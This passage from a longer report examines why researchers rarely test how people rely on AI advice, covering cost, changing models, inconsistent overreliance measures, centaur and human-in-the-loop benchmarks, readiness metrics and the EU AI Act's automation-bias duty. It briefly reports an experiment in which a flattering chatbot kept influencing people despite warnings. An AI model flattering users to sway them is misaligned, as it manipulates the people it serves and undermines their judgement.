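A designer has to test a chatbot with people to find out whether it improves their decisions. Researchers have run many such tests, and the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues alone includes 451 experiments on generative AI. But only 54 of these, about one in eight, measured how well the AI did by itself. Researchers also calculate overreliance in different ways, and companies have since replaced many of the models tested. Designers mainly lack results they can compare with each other and apply to a current model.

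### How often researchers test AI with people

Explainable AI is the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on the subject in a large database. They identified only 128 (0.7%) that reported an evaluation with people.

The true share is probably much higher. Suh and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 papers for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback", which left 253 papers to read. Their search terms did not include "user study" or "participants", so the search probably missed many experiments described in those words. They argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. But they also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which about one in five evaluated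 a method with users. The two reviews cover different papers, but in both, most researchers who claimed to make AI understandable had not checked this with users.

Some of the 128 evaluations also provide little evidence about reliance. In many, participants judged only whether an explanation seemed clear, or which of two they preferred. People can find an explanation clear and still accept wrong advice because of it.

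In a second count, this time of research on AI agents, *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that 118 of 134 academic studies, or 88%, scored the AI's output entirely automatically. Xia and colleagues ran their main search in June 2024, before most of today's agents existed. They also counted how output was scored, which doesn't show whether people used the AI. ChatBench had human participants but could mark their multiple-choice answers automatically, and a panel of doctors can grade a chatbot that no patient has used. Companies may also differ from universities, since 15 of the 27 tools and frameworks that Xia and colleagues found outside the academic literature involved human evaluators.

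Both counts show that researchers can publish work on AI meant for people without involving people in their studies. Neither count measures how many AI systems researchers have tested for reliance.

### Cost and recruitment

The best-documented obstacle is the cost of finding participants. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI. One expert had studied the use of AI in law but recruited students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. The 16 studies the experts discussed had a median of 110 participants, and the smallest had fewer than 20.

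The cost of studies with human participants matters most when a new model appears. A company can run an existing benchmark on the new model without recruiting anyone. One expert described reviewers who asked how other models would have done, a question that could be answered only by recruiting a new group of people.

*Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026), which calls for more tests of people and AI together, adds that researchers need approval from an ethics board before they can start. It gives no figures for how long approval takes, so the delay is plausible but unmeasured.

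However, *Cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes these studies as "relatively easy and cheap to do". This may be true when members of the public can do the task online, as in many of the experiments described earlier. Cost is therefore a better explanation for the shortage of studies with doctors and lawyers than for the shortage of experiments that measure the AI alone, since that measurement requires no extra participants.

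### Models that change or disappear

Researchers often publish results about a model that few people still use. Bean and colleagues tested people with GPT-4o and two other models in 2024 and published the results in 2026. Agarwal and colleagues also tested people with GPT-4o in 2024, and they updated their results for GPT-5.6 Sol by calculation, without recruiting new participants.

A model can even change during a study. Paskov and colleagues report that one of their experts noticed a model refusing more requests after an update, and the team could no longer use the earlier version. If some participants use the old version and others the new one, researchers can't treat them as users of the same AI. If the update affects all AI users equally, the comparison between people with and without AI is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product.

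Users also change. Another expert said the same people might do better six months later simply because they were more familiar with chatbots. Better results in a newer study might therefore come from a better model, more practised users or both.

This problem is well documented, but it affects some studies more than others. A study of how much a particular chatbot helps patients goes out of date much faster than one in which researchers set how often the AI is right, as in the used-car experiment.

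### No common score

A benchmark gives every model a score on the same tasks, so anyone can rank them. Reliance research has no equivalent. Our doctor's 100 readings gave an overreliance rate of 5%, 12.5% or 50%, depending on which cases the researcher counted.

In the studies that Paskov and colleagues' experts described, some comparison groups also had basic internet search, while others had different software or access to human experts. The same chatbot will look more useful when compared with no help than with a good search engine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological misuse, warns that search engines now include AI. A group with internet access may therefore get help from AI even if the researchers meant it to work without any.

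*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), citing a 2024 source, describes the evaluation of advanced AI as a field with "virtually no established standards of best practice". Its guidelines are an attempt to provide such standards.

A common score would not make results carry over from one task to another. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, a disclaimer appeared to improve reliance on logic questions but not on estimates of how many jellybeans were in a jar. Benchmarks have the same weakness, since a model's exam score poorly predicts how well patients will do when they use it. A company can respond by testing the model on many more benchmarks, but running many more experiments on people is much harder.

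The differences in measures and results are well documented, and they make studies hard to combine. They may also discourage researchers from running new studies, but this is conjecture.

### Rewards and the divide between fields

Kulveit and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers have little incentive to study people using AI. They write that the field conventionally considers a problem solved when the best system, working alone, outperforms people. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* traces this habit to the Turing test, in which a machine succeeds by passing for a human. If the goal is to replace people, human help seems like a distraction.

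This account is plausible, but neither source offers data on rewards, such as whether papers with leaderboard results are easier to publish. One popular leaderboard, LMArena, also depends entirely on people, who compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Kulveit and colleagues cite its success as a sign that large-scale tests with people can work. But the votes record which answers people prefer, and people may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, as Fregosi and colleagues' usefulness ratings suggest.

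The evidence is somewhat better for a divide between machine learning, where researchers build models, and human-computer interaction, where researchers study how people use them. In 2017, Miller and colleagues found that none of 23 papers from a workshop on explainable AI had tested its method with people. Only 11 of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues examined cited the Miller paper, and five of those 11 also had no human evaluation.

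Machine-learning researchers can't simply borrow the other field's methods. Kulveit and colleagues explain that that field's established ways of measuring trust or mental effort rely on questionnaires, interviews or trained observers. These don't suit a leaderboard with hundreds of entries from anonymous teams. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab adds that many machine-learning teams have little experience designing experiments.

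Still, eight of the 16 studies in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had social scientists on the team, so the divide is not complete. Nobody has measured how many more reliance studies closer collaboration between the two fields would produce.

### Testing people and AI together

Kulveit and colleagues want developers to keep using ordinary benchmarks to screen every new version of a model, because they are fast and cheap. Developers would then try out designs on "surrogates", AI models that imitate users, and save tests with real people for systems close to release.

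The surrogates are the weakest part of this plan. The simulated users in the previous section made too few of the mistakes people make, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that current surrogates probably underrepresent people's biases, tiredness and diversity. An interface could pass a test with surrogates that never get tired, then fail with a doctor at the end of a long shift. Checking surrogates against real people also reduces the savings from using them.

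Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with programming. Developers would fix real problems from open-source projects, either alone or with an AI, and the AI would also attempt them alone. Researchers would record how often developers accepted or overrode the AI's suggestions and whether they were right to. They would test the developers' own skills before and after. This design, still a proposal, would provide the AI-only score that most experiments lack.

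Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, call for more "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, explains how to score them. For model $i$, performance is

$$Y = f_i(K, L),$$

where $K$ is the amount of computing the AI may use and $L$ is the number of minutes of human time. Setting $K$ to zero gives the person's score alone, and setting $L$ to zero gives the AI's. The slope $\partial f_i / \partial L$ shows how much another minute of human time would add.

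The formula is useful because it includes the cost of people's time, but its results depend heavily on the interface. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about raised accuracy and more than halved the time people spent. So a model that ranks first with one interface might not rank first with another.

A joint score can also hide overreliance, because a person who accepts everything from an accurate AI will score well. To detect this, evaluators would need to record what people do when the AI is wrong, but the lab treats recording the interaction as optional. The lab says on its page that its own centaur evaluations are still in preparation.

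### Two benchmarks that involve people

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 students and recent graduates on programming tasks. Each person did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and had up to an hour for each. The main model was Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic has since replaced. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Tasks passed | Share |
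|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 3 of 450 | 0.7% |
| People alone | 17 of 90 | 18.9% |
| People with AI | 28 of 90 | 31.1% |

People and AI together did better than either alone, and the improvement over people alone was statistically significant. But the researchers designed the tasks to need both. They kept a type of task only if their baseline model solved no more than 5% of the trial versions and each of the other leading models solved no more than 10%. They also added repetitive work that is slow to do by hand. The result shows that people and AI can do better together than either alone on such tasks, but not how common these tasks are in real programming.

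The benchmark also provides little evidence of how well people judged the AI's advice. About half of the participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI suggested. This figure does not separate good suggestions from bad ones, although most of the best performers said they had adopted such an approach.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a task may stop needing a person as models improve. A benchmark of this kind would need new tasks for each generation of models, which would make scores from different years hard to compare.

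*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 322 real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, chosen to be simple and well defined. Experienced freelancers listed the requirements for each job, and an agent's work counted as complete only if it met every critical and important one. When an agent failed, a freelancer could explain what was wrong and let it try again.

| Model | Completed at first attempt | Completed after one round of feedback |
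|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

Gains of 11 to 14 percentage points followed feedback, but some of the improvement may come from having a second attempt. The researchers work for Upwork, which has a commercial interest in showing that freelancers add value to AI.

They also give a rule for when feedback is worth paying for. If one method costs more than another but succeeds more often, the job must be worth at least

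$$V^* = \frac{\text{extra cost}}{\text{gain in success rate}}.$$

If feedback costs $10 and raises the success rate by 12 points, for example, it pays only for jobs worth more than about $83.

UpBench measures how well an AI uses a person's corrections. It does not measure reliance, which concerns how well a person uses the AI's output. The feedback also came from an expert with a checklist, while a client who orders a translation because she doesn't speak the language could not point out its mistakes.

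### Measuring whether people are ready to use an AI

*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) proposes measures of whether people are prepared to work with an AI. They cover the quality of decisions, how people use advice, the harm it causes and what people learn over time. Some can be calculated for the doctor who read 82 of 100 X-rays correctly alone and 85 with software that was right on 86.

| Measure | Result for the doctor |
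|---|---|
| Gain compared with the doctor alone | 3 images |
| Gain compared with the software alone | −1 image |
| Wrong labels accepted | 7 of 14 |
| Right readings changed to wrong ones | 1 image |
| Regret | 9 images |

Regret is the gap between her results and those of someone who always picks the right answer when either she or the software has it. At least one of them was right on 94 images, and her final answers were right on 85, so her regret was nine images. Part of this loss may be unavoidable, and Lee treats 94 as an upper limit rather than a target.

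The measures of learning would fill a larger gap, because most of the experiments described earlier ended after a single session. Lee suggests testing whether people still recognise the AI's failures later, and whether they can apply what they learned to new cases or a new version of the model.

Lee wants to calculate the measures from records of what people do on the screen. But a hospital would also need confirmed diagnoses for at least a sample of patients, and an interface that asks for the doctor's own reading before showing the AI's advice. Lee does not specify what score would make someone ready.

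One of Paskov and colleagues' experts suggested a cheaper source of evidence. Companies often release new products gradually, so researchers could compare people who already have a product with those still waiting for it. A group of hospitals could introduce a new interface at one site after another, in random order, and learn how it affects decisions without recruiting study participants. They would need to keep the model unchanged during the comparison, which may require the supplier's agreement.

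### What developers report and what the law requires

AI developers usually publish a system card, sometimes called a model card, describing a new model's capabilities and risks. When these documents report tests with people, the tests often examine misuse, for example whether an AI helps someone plan a biological attack. Such tests measure whether people succeed with the AI's help, but usually not how often they accept its mistakes.

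Readers may also struggle to interpret the results. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts said that model cards often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something in detail. Developers sometimes omit such details for safety reasons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers at least explain what a small study can and can't detect.

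Kulveit and colleagues ask developers to report how well people work with each new model as well as the model's benchmark scores, which suggests that this is not yet standard practice. Developers could collect some of this information in studies they already run by recording participants' own answers before they see the AI's advice and checking whether each piece of advice was right.

European law gives some developers another reason to study reliance. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many systems used in hiring, education and credit decisions. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, companies must also enable them to remain aware that they may rely on the system too much, which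 Article 14 calls automation bias.

The article requires that awareness be made possible, but it doesn't limit how many wrong outputs people may accept or prescribe an experiment to measure this. Awareness may not be enough. In an experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, the stronger warnings made people trust a flattering chatbot less but did not detectably reduce its influence on them. A company that only added a paragraph about automation bias to its manual might therefore change very little, whether or not a regulator accepted it.

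The duty does not apply yet. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amending law had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for systems that count as high-risk because of what people use them for, such as hiring, and the later one is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, which probably includes much medical software. Most everyday uses of a general chatbot fall outside Article 14, even when someone asks it for medical advice.

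### Will better models solve the problem?

Some people expect reliance to matter less as AI improves. *Cyborg evals* suggests comparing a model's score with the score of the same model plus a person. If the scores are equal, the person adds nothing, and how well she relies on the AI no longer affects the result.

Some recent evidence supports this view. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people would add only 0.3 percentage points to GPT-5.6 Sol's fact-checking accuracy. But the American doctors who worked with GPT-5.4 still had something to contribute, even though leading models scored higher on their own.

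The comparison in *Cyborg evals* also requires tests with people, because a benchmark can show that a model outperforms a person but not whether she would improve on the model's results by working with it. A poor interface could make her seem redundant in such a test by preventing her from using what she knows.

When a person stays responsible, the AI's remaining errors may be harder to catch, because rarer errors give her less reason to check and fewer chances to learn what they look like. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues add in *Human-AI Complementarity* that as AI takes on more complex tasks, people find its work harder to verify.

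Harder-to-catch errors don't necessarily make a better model worse overall. Let $e$ be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong and $c$ the share of those errors that people catch. The share of outputs with an error that gets through is then

$$e(1-c).$$

Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time and doctors catch half of its errors, so errors get through in 2.5% of cases. If a new model is wrong only 1% of the time, errors get through in at most 1% of cases, even if the doctors stop checking. But if the new model is wrong 3% of the time and the doctors catch only a tenth of its errors, errors get through in 2.7% of cases, slightly more than before. A large improvement in a model can therefore make up for careless checking, but a small one may not. The remaining errors could also be more serious than the ones the new model avoids.

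To predict which will happen, researchers need to know how quickly $c$ falls as $e$ falls. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands offers at most a hint, because it didn't compare agents with different error rates.

Rare errors are also much more expensive to study. Suppose researchers want to know whether a new interface cuts acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a standard statistical test, they need about 390 decisions about wrong advice with each interface, assuming the decisions are independent. The less often the AI is wrong, the more decisions they need in total to reach that number.

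| AI's error rate | Decisions needed with each interface |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 780 |
| 5% | about 7,800 |
| 1% | about 39,000 |

This may help explain why the AI in so many experiments is wrong in a quarter to half of cases. But people who see an AI fail that often may become more suspicious of it than of a product that rarely fails, so these experiments could underestimate how often people accept errors when errors are rare.

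Researchers could get closer to real conditions by planting occasional errors in ordinary work. If 20 doctors each read 100 images a day and one label in 100 were a planted error, they would need about 20 working days per interface to reach 39,000 readings. The hospital would have to correct every planted error before it could affect a patient.
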